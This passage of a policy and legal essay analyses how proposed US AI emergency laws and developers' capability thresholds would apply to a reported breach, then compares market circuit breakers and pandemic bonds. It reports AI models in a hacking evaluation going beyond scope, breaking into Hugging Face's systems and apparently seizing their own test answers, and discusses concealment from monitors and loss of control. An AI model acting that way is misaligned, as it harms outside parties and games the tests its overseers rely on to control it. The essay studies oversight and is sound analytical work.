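Only a few facts about the breach bear on the wording. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, OpenAI said that the breach happened during an internal evaluation "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The evaluation measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could break into computer systems. According to Nairametrics, the models went beyond the evaluation's intended scope and reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. They seem to have been trying to get the answers to their own test.

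Most of the incident types in the AI Kill Switch Act do not fit this breach. These accounts mention no instruction to shut down, no deaths, and no losses near $100 million. The agents might have concealed something from OpenAI's monitoring, but the days OpenAI took to trace the intrusion to them do not show that they did. To use the remaining type, the loss-of-control scenario, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to reach three disputable conclusions: that the breach fell outside structured testing, that the bill covers the company and its unreleased model, and that the models were pursuing a goal OpenAI did not intend.

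### Was it still a test?

OpenAI's lawyers would have a good textual argument that the evaluation was still structured testing. The drafters defined red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain requirements, including that it takes place in a controlled environment, but they did not define "structured testing" itself. If all structured testing had to happen in a controlled environment, they would not have needed to list this as a further requirement for red-teaming. So structured testing can take place in an uncontrolled environment, and an evaluation remains structured testing even if something escapes from it.

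The Secretary's lawyers could reply that when a car in a crash test breaks through the laboratory wall, the people it hits on the street are not taking part in the test. Likewise, Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's evaluation, and its database was not part of the design that made the testing structured. The lawyers could add that legislators exempt testing so that developers can provoke bad behaviour where it will not hurt anyone. If the exemption still applied after an agent left the test environment, an evaluation that killed ten people in another city would not be a covered incident.

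The Secretary has the better case, mainly because of that last consequence. But the argument uses the exemption's purpose to narrow the exemption's wording, as Fuller would have recommended, and this gives the government more power. Anyone who preferred Hart's method for the model that helps design pathogens should be somewhat uncomfortable with that, but not greatly, because "outside" is unclear in this case and purpose is a reasonable guide when the wording doesn't settle the question.

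The drafters could try to fix this by requiring all structured testing to take place in a controlled environment. Officials would then have to decide whether OpenAI's environment was controlled on the morning of the breach, when staff believed it was but a way out already existed.

Another repair would be to borrow wording from the FRONTIER Act, a bill that makes developers report a model that deceives them, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". A similar phrase in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt only the behaviour that a test was trying to produce. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to produce exploitation, but the computers exploited belonged to a real company. Officials would have to decide whether that was "such behavior", which again depends on what OpenAI intended.

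### Does the bill cover an unreleased model?

The Secretary can give orders only to a "covered entity". A company qualifies if it operates covered technology, makes "such technology" available to others, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

Those words are more naturally read as referring to the same system throughout. A model that OpenAI has not released is not available to others and has earned nothing, so OpenAI would not be a covered entity for that model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill roughly this way and asks whether it would apply to the breach. The sponsors' announcement also mentioned future cases in which "deployed" models go rogue.

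On the other reading, availability and revenue are tests of the company, and OpenAI passes them because of the models it sells. The bill then applies to every OpenAI system that meets the definition of covered technology, which depends on the cost of computing, whether or not the system has been released. The bill also requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which suggests that a company may have several covered technologies.

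The strongest argument for this second reading is that legislators who want a kill switch for the most powerful AI systems are very unlikely to have meant to exempt each one for its first year. Suppose a company releases its most powerful model in January and fifty million people are using it by March. If each model had to earn its own $500 million, the bill would not apply to this one until the following January at the earliest, because it earned nothing in the previous calendar year.

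So the bill probably covers the unreleased model, though a judge who gave more weight to its grammar could disagree. The Secretary could also base an order on GPT-5.6 Sol, but if the order covered only that model, the more capable one would keep running.

This is a doubt about meaning, and the Secretary could settle it by rule, because "covered entity" is one of the definitions the Secretary updates. Making the rule in advance would be a sensible way to close the gap, but making it the week after a breach would look like changing the standard to get a particular result.

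### What did OpenAI intend?

Adam Thierer, a critic of the bill who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, told Reason magazine that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). OpenAI could also use his remark as a defence, since the evaluation prompted the models to exploit weaknesses in computer systems and they did so.

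One reply is that nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to break into another company. OpenAI wanted to measure how capable the models were, and a model that obtains the answers spoils the measurement.

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought of Hugging Face when they wrote the prompt. Even so, OpenAI can truthfully say that it did not mean the models to attack a stranger. Wittgenstein imagines a similar case in which someone asks me to show the children a game, I teach them to gamble with dice, and the person protests that they didn't mean that sort of game. The protest is fair even if gambling had never crossed their mind. Thierer's description is accurate only if we describe what OpenAI asked for very broadly.

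However, the bill's definition of a loss of control requires an unintended *goal*, which gives OpenAI a better argument than Thierer's. If I tell you to win a race and you take a taxi, you have done something I did not intend, but you were pursuing the goal I gave you. Similarly, if the models broke into Hugging Face in order to do well on the evaluation, the break-in was a means to the goal OpenAI had set. The clause on deaths and damage would cover an unintended means because it uses the word "conduct", but the definition of a loss of control does not use that word.

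The Secretary could answer that getting hold of the solutions was also a goal, just as someone who robs a bank to pay a debt has the goal of robbing the bank. The drafters' examples support this answer. The drafters count a system changing its safety restrictions without permission as loss of control, though a system usually does this for the sake of something else, so they apparently did not mean to count only ultimate aims. But if each example counts only when an unintended goal lies behind it, the examples do not settle whether getting the solutions was such a goal.

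The examples probably favour the Secretary. But Kelsen would have placed both findings inside the frame, and more evidence might not move either of them out of it. Suppose the logs showed that the agents were less interested in the answers than in how OpenAI would mark the test. Officials would then have to decide whether finding out about the marking was a separate goal or part of trying to do well. A definition of "goal" also looks hard to write, since almost any action can be a means to one thing and the goal of something else. Of the three disputes about the breach, this one is closest to a pure application problem.

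### Three officials, three doubts

An official might think that the Secretary has the better case on each of the three points and still conclude that the breach was not a covered incident. If the Secretary has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each point, and the points are independent, the chance of being right on all three is only about 34 per cent.

Something similar can happen when several people give advice. Suppose the Homeland Security Secretary thinks the breach was still part of a test but accepts the other two points. The Commerce Secretary doubts only that the bill covers the unreleased model, and the Director of National Intelligence doubts only that the goal was unintended. If they vote point by point, each point passes two to one, so they find that a covered incident has occurred. If they vote directly on that question, all three vote no.

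The bill avoids this puzzle by having one person make the determination. But it does not specify whether that person should combine the advice point by point or ask for overall conclusions, and in this case the result would depend on the method.

### A prediction in place of a classification

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these disputes. It covers development and internal use, so it does not matter whether OpenAI had released the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for testing. OpenAI's intentions would not matter much either, since a cyberattack counts if it happens without meaningful human oversight.

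The word "meaningful" could be hard to apply. OpenAI's staff had set up the evaluation and were presumably receiving its results, which is a form of oversight. But they did not know that their agents were inside another company, and most people would say their oversight was not meaningful, at least during that time.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's continued use of the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No published account suggests that the breach itself came close to causing fifty casualties or a billion dollars in property losses, so under this bill it matters mainly as evidence of what the models might do next.

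To support a finding of imminent risk, the Secretary could point out that the models had entered a company's live systems without instructions to do so, and that the next system they entered might belong to a hospital or a bank. According to Nairametrics, the models were also more capable of attacking on their own than the researchers had expected, so OpenAI's assurances about the next evaluation would deserve less trust.

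A developer opposing the finding would say that taking the answers to a test is a long way from killing or injuring fifty people. The finding must also concern the risk on the day the Secretary makes it, and OpenAI had announced stronger protections for future training and evaluations. The case against the finding seems stronger on the published facts, because they describe an alarming ability but not how it would lead to damage on that scale. Officials who had examined the unreleased model might know something that changed this.

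This doubt differs from the three that a minister might have about whether a model has resisted an instruction. It is a doubt about future facts, so no log or forensic examination can settle it in time. It may not be possible to settle it later either. If the Secretary suspends the model and no disaster follows, that could be because the order prevented one or because none was going to happen.

It would be very hard to learn from a Commerce Secretary's record whether they were a good judge of imminent risk. We can judge a weather forecaster by comparing hundreds of warnings with the weather that followed, but a Secretary might issue two or three emergency orders in a whole term, and each order would change the outcome the Secretary had predicted. We could still criticise a prediction by examining the evidence for it.

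The clause on deaths and damage in the AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem, because its findings are easier to test but it applies only after the harm has happened. Officials can count ten deaths and a court can check the count, although they may still argue about what caused them. The other incidents in the bill, such as a model concealing something or pursuing an unintended goal, can occur before anyone is harmed, but those are the clauses whose application people are most likely to dispute.

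The FRONTIER Act also uses the phrase "loss of control", but does not define it. A loss of control does not by itself permit an emergency order under the Act, but it is one kind of "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The developer is therefore the first to interpret the phrase. Because "control" has more than one ordinary sense, OpenAI could say that it never lost control, since it could have switched the models off at any time, or it could admit that it did, since it did not know what they were doing.

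In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language about containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Legislators would be wise to write a containment clause, which could settle how the bill treats a model that leaves its test environment. It would be the second time in a few weeks that someone had revisited the wording because of this incident.

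The table shows that the main terms in the two bills raise different kinds of doubt. In the last column, "either" means the term can apply whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

| Term | Main kind of doubt | Who makes the finding | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | | | |
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | Meaning (whose interference?) and application (finishing a task first) | Homeland Security Secretary | Either |
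| Unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Facts (what caused the loss?) and meaning (unintended by whom?) | Homeland Security Secretary | After |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Facts (why did the system leave something out?) | Homeland Security Secretary | Either |
| Loss-of-control scenario | Application (was this goal one that the developer intended?) | Homeland Security Secretary | Either |
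| "Structured testing" | Meaning, then application once an agent leaves the test environment | Homeland Security Secretary | Either |
| "Covered entity" | Meaning (must each model pass the tests?) | Homeland Security Secretary, who can also change the definition by rule | Either |
| **FRONTIER Act** | | | |
| "Present or impending" | Meaning (how near must the harm be?) | Commerce Secretary | Usually before |
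| Foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses | Prediction, and application (how likely is "material"?) | Commerce Secretary | Usually before |
| "Loss of control" | Meaning (able to stop the model, or able to direct it?) | The developer, when deciding whether to report | Either |

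## How have AI developers decided that their own thresholds were reached?

No official has made a finding under either bill, because neither is law, but AI developers have been making findings under their own rules since at least 2025. The "if" in an if-then commitment is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Such a threshold is an emergency trigger that a company writes for itself, so these companies have some of the experience that governments lack in applying triggers.

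### Who makes the finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

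1. Without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits") "of all severity levels".
2. It can devise and carry out a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Someone has to apply words like "reasonably", "many" and "novel". OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for a closer study. The determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as the scores. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse these decisions.

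OpenAI's chief executive settles whether a model has reached the threshold and what to do about it, and also approves changes to the framework. The chief executive therefore has more of the powers that would make an interpreter sovereign than the minister in the invented statute. The main limit is that these powers extend only to OpenAI's own models.

Developers also face a different temptation from ministers, who gain power from a finding and so might make one too readily. The worry with developers is that they will make too few findings, because they lose time and money when they make one.

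### From precaution to finding

Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They are meant to stop people from using the model to help make weapons of mass destruction and from stealing its weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its policy requires them both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

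Anthropic did rule out that the model needed the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels work. Even if that answers the charge of breaking a promise, outsiders will find it hard to assess whether Anthropic was right to rule out ASL-4 without a public definition of that level.

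OpenAI first deployed a system at High biological capability in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It gave its first High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. But OpenAI could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's main cybersecurity tests.

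GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, varied across the three tests. It did no better on hacking puzzles of professional difficulty. On a test of how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent, up from 87. In simulated computer networks, it completed 80 per cent of the attack scenarios, up from 53. OpenAI warned that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since none of them included a well-defended target. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attacks.

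The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful to convey that doubt when he announced, according to Fortune (2026), that this was "our first model that hits 'high'".

OpenAI made the first Critical finding in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding.

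In the meantime, Astra had earned a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test material had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from twenty recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During this test, Astra found two other flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

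This is strong evidence, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its own product. But the framework requires attacks on "many" systems, while the announcement describes a browser, an operating system and the flaws in V8, and does not specify which of the two conditions Astra met. OpenAI also summarises the threshold as exploiting flaws in many systems "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention", and the summary omits the severity levels. The wording is probably a simplification for general readers, since the full definition appears later in the announcement. Still, someone had to judge that these results were enough, and the announcement does not give readers enough information to reconstruct that judgement.

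Outsiders had already applied the same words to other models and reached a different conclusion. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several experts thought the models involved looked Critical. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this. He also saw how OpenAI might dispute it, because it was unclear whether the exploits covered "all severity levels", and the threshold might require an exploit that gave deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer the question when Nolan asked.

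In August OpenAI said that the breach had not involved Astra, and that it had rated one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It later called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not given that rating to the other, unreleased model in the breach either.

### What does it take to rule something out?

The phrase "cannot rule out" works as a rule for resolving doubt. The developer acts unless it has shown that the model is not dangerous, so it acts even without proof of danger.

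There is a good argument for adding safeguards before there is proof that a model has a dangerous capability. Let *p* be the probability that it has the capability, *C* the loss from adding safeguards it doesn't need, and *L* the loss from leaving out safeguards it does need. If the safeguards work, adding them has the lower expected loss when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is nineteen times *C*, the developer should add them once *p* exceeds one in twenty, which is far short of proof.

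But somebody still has to judge whether *p* is above or below one in twenty. The new rule shifts the difficult cases from models that might just have reached the threshold to models that might just be far enough below it. Mistakes about these models are less dangerous, but classifying them takes as much judgement as before.

Taken literally, the phrase would apply to every model. OpenAI's framework treats any single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools or techniques might bring out more. If so, no number of failed attempts to elicit a capability could rule it out. Yet OpenAI ruled out a High rating for self-improvement in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, just as Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4. Both companies must mean that they were confident enough, but the phrase doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

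The rule was also made for doubts about facts, such as whether Astra could break into a particular system, and it fits doubts about the meaning of a word less well. Even if OpenAI's staff knew everything that Astra could do, they might disagree about whether it could attack "many" systems. If they treated every disputable case as Critical, they would still have to judge which cases were disputable, as a minister with a default clause would. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that "many" has borderline cases and that it can also be unclear whether a case is borderline.

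The rule is still useful because it let OpenAI tighten security around Astra more than three weeks before it made the full finding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has also combined the rule with a deadline. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have thirty minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff still have to judge what counts as conclusive, but the deadline limits how long the model can keep working while they decide.

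The rule is attractive in a developer's policy because it restrains the company that applies it, but legislators should be careful about borrowing it. A minister could hardly ever rule out that a powerful model presents a catastrophic risk, so a statute that let the minister act whenever that risk could not be ruled out would come close to letting the minister act "whenever the minister thinks it desirable".

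The required restraint is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. One possible defense is that OpenAI had not yet found the model to be Critical. Another is that the halt ends as soon as OpenAI has specified a suitable standard, even if it has not yet met that standard everywhere. On that reading, the length of the halt depends largely on how quickly OpenAI can write down a standard it considers adequate.

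The framework does not describe such a standard in detail. OpenAI published the framework in April 2025 and expected to update it before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI used the 2025 definition for its finding on 1 September.

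### "In conjunction with"

The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute about what OpenAI had promised to do next. A table in OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards it will require for High cybersecurity capability, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The table entry for them includes no other condition.

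According to the neighbouring column, on the risks that a High model creates, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the first column literally, so a High rating alone required the safeguards, and it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI applied the second column's condition to the first as well, so it needed the safeguards only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in the system card, the company said it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when both conditions were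 met. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The column of safeguards is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to ask which risk each safeguard is for. In that row, safeguards against misalignment clearly address only the risk that involves long-range autonomy. Fuller would have approved of this way of reading. Some evidence also suggests that the clause puzzled people before anyone had a stake in it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the clause as the Midas Project later did, but added "probably".

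The Midas Project's reading is better, though. The list of requirements contains no such condition. An appendix to the framework also describes how OpenAI might show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one way is to show that the model lacks "autonomous capability". If OpenAI can satisfy the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy, the requirement presumably applies to such models too.

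Whether the requirement applied affects the burden of proof. If it did, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously over long periods, whereas on OpenAI's reading it was enough to have no evidence that the model could. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, although a spokesperson said that internal experts had confirmed the results. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

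OpenAI resolved two doubts about the same model in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. The two capabilities are closely related. One way for a model to be High is to automate a cyber operation from start to finish, and doing this without human direction is very close to what OpenAI defines as long-range autonomy. If OpenAI could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, it is difficult to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The card also reports that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

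A company usually has the final say on what its own voluntary policy means, but California's SB 53 has changed that for large AI developers. Since January 2026, the law has required them to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has forbidden them to make misleading statements about their compliance. A developer can write a weak framework or amend it, but must follow the version in force. The Midas Project therefore alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as a promise. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

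Once a law requires a company to keep its promises, the company's private intentions should count for less than how a reasonable reader would understand its words. Otherwise, any developer could escape the law by finding an ambiguity in its own wording. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, and that seems right. OpenAI published the clarification in the same document that announced the High rating, when it first had something to gain from the clarification in cybersecurity.

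The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the complaint that developers assess themselves, and adds that they also write the standards for the assessment. SB 53 gives a public official a reason to check a developer's assessment, but the developer still sets the standard.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot confirm

Each developer also sets a different standard. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several of these policies. Anthropic's thresholds cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to do AI research autonomously. OpenAI's include cybersecurity but not nuclear weapons, a risk it studies without setting a threshold. A government that waited for a developer to announce a Critical cybersecurity finding might therefore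 never get one if the dangerous model belonged to a company with no such threshold.

Mengesha and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a published threshold. Outsiders do run tests. For example, government institutes in the United States and Britain had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, as did Irregular. But the developer controls what they can test, and OpenAI's leadership decides what the results mean. Mengesha and colleagues want states to have the power to harmonise, verify and enforce developers' commitments, because they expect commercial pressure to defeat voluntary restraint.

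They also suggest that governments could prepare without first agreeing on thresholds, by imagining a wide range of AI crises and asking which government abilities would be useful in each. The crises fall into four classes, including loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and vary within each class in three ways, including whether somebody intended the harm. Raters then judge whether each ability could be used in time, how much it would help and what side effects it would have. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every strategy a government might adopt. One exception was a strategy that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing models already in use.

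The pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and no more than two people rated each, so the authors treat the ranking as tentative. If the result holds in a larger trial, governments could start preparing while they still disagree about where the danger begins. That would help, but it would not help them determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A government can train staff and set up telephone lines without that finding, but it needs the finding to order a model offline, unless it has a power that does not depend on one.

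Zhang and colleagues would instead make developers' thresholds part of a state's emergency planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as risks to monitor and prevent. China's emergency law divides the handling of disasters into prevention, watching for warning signs, rescue, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain a policy with thresholds and planned safeguards. Writing the policy would be part of prevention, and testing models against it would be part of watching for warning signs. They compare these requirements to requiring fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes.

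There is good reason to want a legal requirement. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Companies can also withdraw promises they have kept so far. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that giving up yes-or-no thresholds could let risk rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

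Thresholds would still be hard to apply if the law required them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model policy with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One of its red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A good textbook lowers those barriers a little, so somebody would have to decide how much they must be lowered to cross the red line.

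Part of one proposed remedy is to develop standard tests that companies, regulators and independent evaluators can all use. These would help settle doubts about what a model can do and make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering test. But when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex, the model passed all three tests whose passing scores had been fixed in advance, and OpenAI still did not know whether it had reached the High capability threshold.

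## Can a numerical or automatic trigger remove the judgement?

OpenAI's staff fixed the passing scores for GPT-5.3-Codex in advance, but they still had to judge what those scores meant. They could have avoided this by making the score itself the trigger, so that any model above it automatically received stricter safeguards. A proxy trigger like this replaces the danger with something easily measured, such as a price fall or a quantity of computing. If a machine also does the measuring and carries out the response, there may seem to be nothing left to interpret.

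### Four halts in March 2020

The best evidence that a numerical trigger can remove the judgement comes from the US stock market. Its market-wide circuit breakers stop all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls a set percentage below its previous close. Before 3:25 in the afternoon, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for fifteen minutes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. A computer system receives a new value of the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses one of these thresholds.

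In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the index fell by 7 per cent on four days, and trading stopped each time. On 16 March this happened one second after the market opened, too soon for any official to have judged that there was a crisis, and none of the halts required that judgement. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, found that more than 9,000 securities halted on time.

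CME, a futures exchange, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff waited on a conference call for someone to announce each halt, then manually halted trading about a minute after the index crossed the threshold. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

It is harder to establish whether the halts helped. The Working Group concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and prices did become steadier after trading resumed. But we cannot know what would have happened without the halts, and the exchanges were assessing their own rules. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports a similar conclusion, but the federation also represents the industry. The index closed more than 7 per cent down on three of the four days, but this is weak evidence against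 the halts, because a halt is meant to give people time to think, and prices may still fall afterwards.

The 7 per cent rule has almost no penumbra, because traders will agree that a fall of 6.9 per cent does not trigger it.

### A morning when the index lagged

It is less obvious what has to fall by 7 per cent. On 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening. SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and itself trades like a share, fell 7.8 per cent. Based on the latest trades on any exchange, the shares it held fell 8 per cent. But the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2 per cent, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not fire.

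Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explained why in findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The company that calculates the index generally uses prices only from the exchange where each share is listed. The New York Stock Exchange opens partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had started trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

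Whether the market had fallen by 7 per cent depended on which prices counted, and someone had settled that long before by choosing the official index. That choice prevented any argument on the day, but it also determined whether trading would stop, and few people would have thought of a choice about how to calculate an average as a decision about emergencies.

Another kind of automatic trigger did fire that morning. After a brief crash in May 2010, regulators had introduced halts for individual securities whose prices moved too far too fast. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 of these halts on 24 August. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds like SPY, and 220 were in other securities. Many of the shares that the funds held had not started trading, and fund prices plunged. (This cannot be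 the whole explanation, because a fund tracking companies listed on Nasdaq was also very volatile, although their shares had opened on schedule.)

Whether these halts were false alarms depends on what danger they were supposed to detect, which a price limit doesn't specify. The prices really had moved, so each halt could be correct under its rule. But a fund's price can collapse far below the value of the shares it holds, and halting trade in the fund then does little to protect anyone from a crisis in the companies that issued those shares. Still, 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halt, so the trigger was not firing indiscriminately.

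### Who chose 7 per cent?

Exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. They set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then 12 and 19 per cent of the index. By January 1997 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was about 4 per cent, so the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

Trading halted for the first time that October, when the Dow had fallen only 4.54 per cent. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the Dow fell further and hit the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. The SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that far on eleven earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence of trouble that would justify a halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the triggers much higher, at 10, 20 and 30 per cent. But in the crash of May 2010 the Dow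 lost about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes, without reaching the first trigger. The present levels date from 2012. The Working Group says that the industry had, in effect, compromised between the two earlier sets of levels.

People still had to judge how large a fall in prices counts as an emergency, but they did so years beforehand and for all cases at once. This let them study decades of prices, decide while nobody was panicking, and correct the number when it turned out to be wrong. Whoever sets a number for AI emergencies will have much less to study. A mistake in 1997 ended trading early one afternoon, and the designers of an AI trigger may not be able to count on learning from mistakes that do so little harm.

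### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank used numerical triggers to raise money for epidemics. Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in an outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014, and international help had come late. The Bank's president wanted money that would be available at once when the next outbreak began. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of "pandemic bonds" and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps. Investors received high interest, but they would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in a 386-page prospectus. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

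- At least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in countries belonging to the Bank's two main lending arms.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 per cent of all cases.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the Bank's member countries were growing exponentially.

AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, had to determine whether an outbreak met the conditions. COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, but AIR needed data up to 13 April to calculate this. It reported the result on 16 April, more than five weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. By then almost 150,000 people had died, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million,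 the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by the end of September.

The Bank argued that the money came early for its poorest members, because they had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the trigger fired. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, answers that these cases came from 59 countries, so there had been earlier signs of a severe crisis. Meenan's argument is better if the money was for stopping an outbreak at the start, as the Bank's president had promised, but the Bank's is better if it was for treating patients once they arrived. The numbers determined when investors had to pay, but deciding whether that was early enough still required a judgement about what the money was for.

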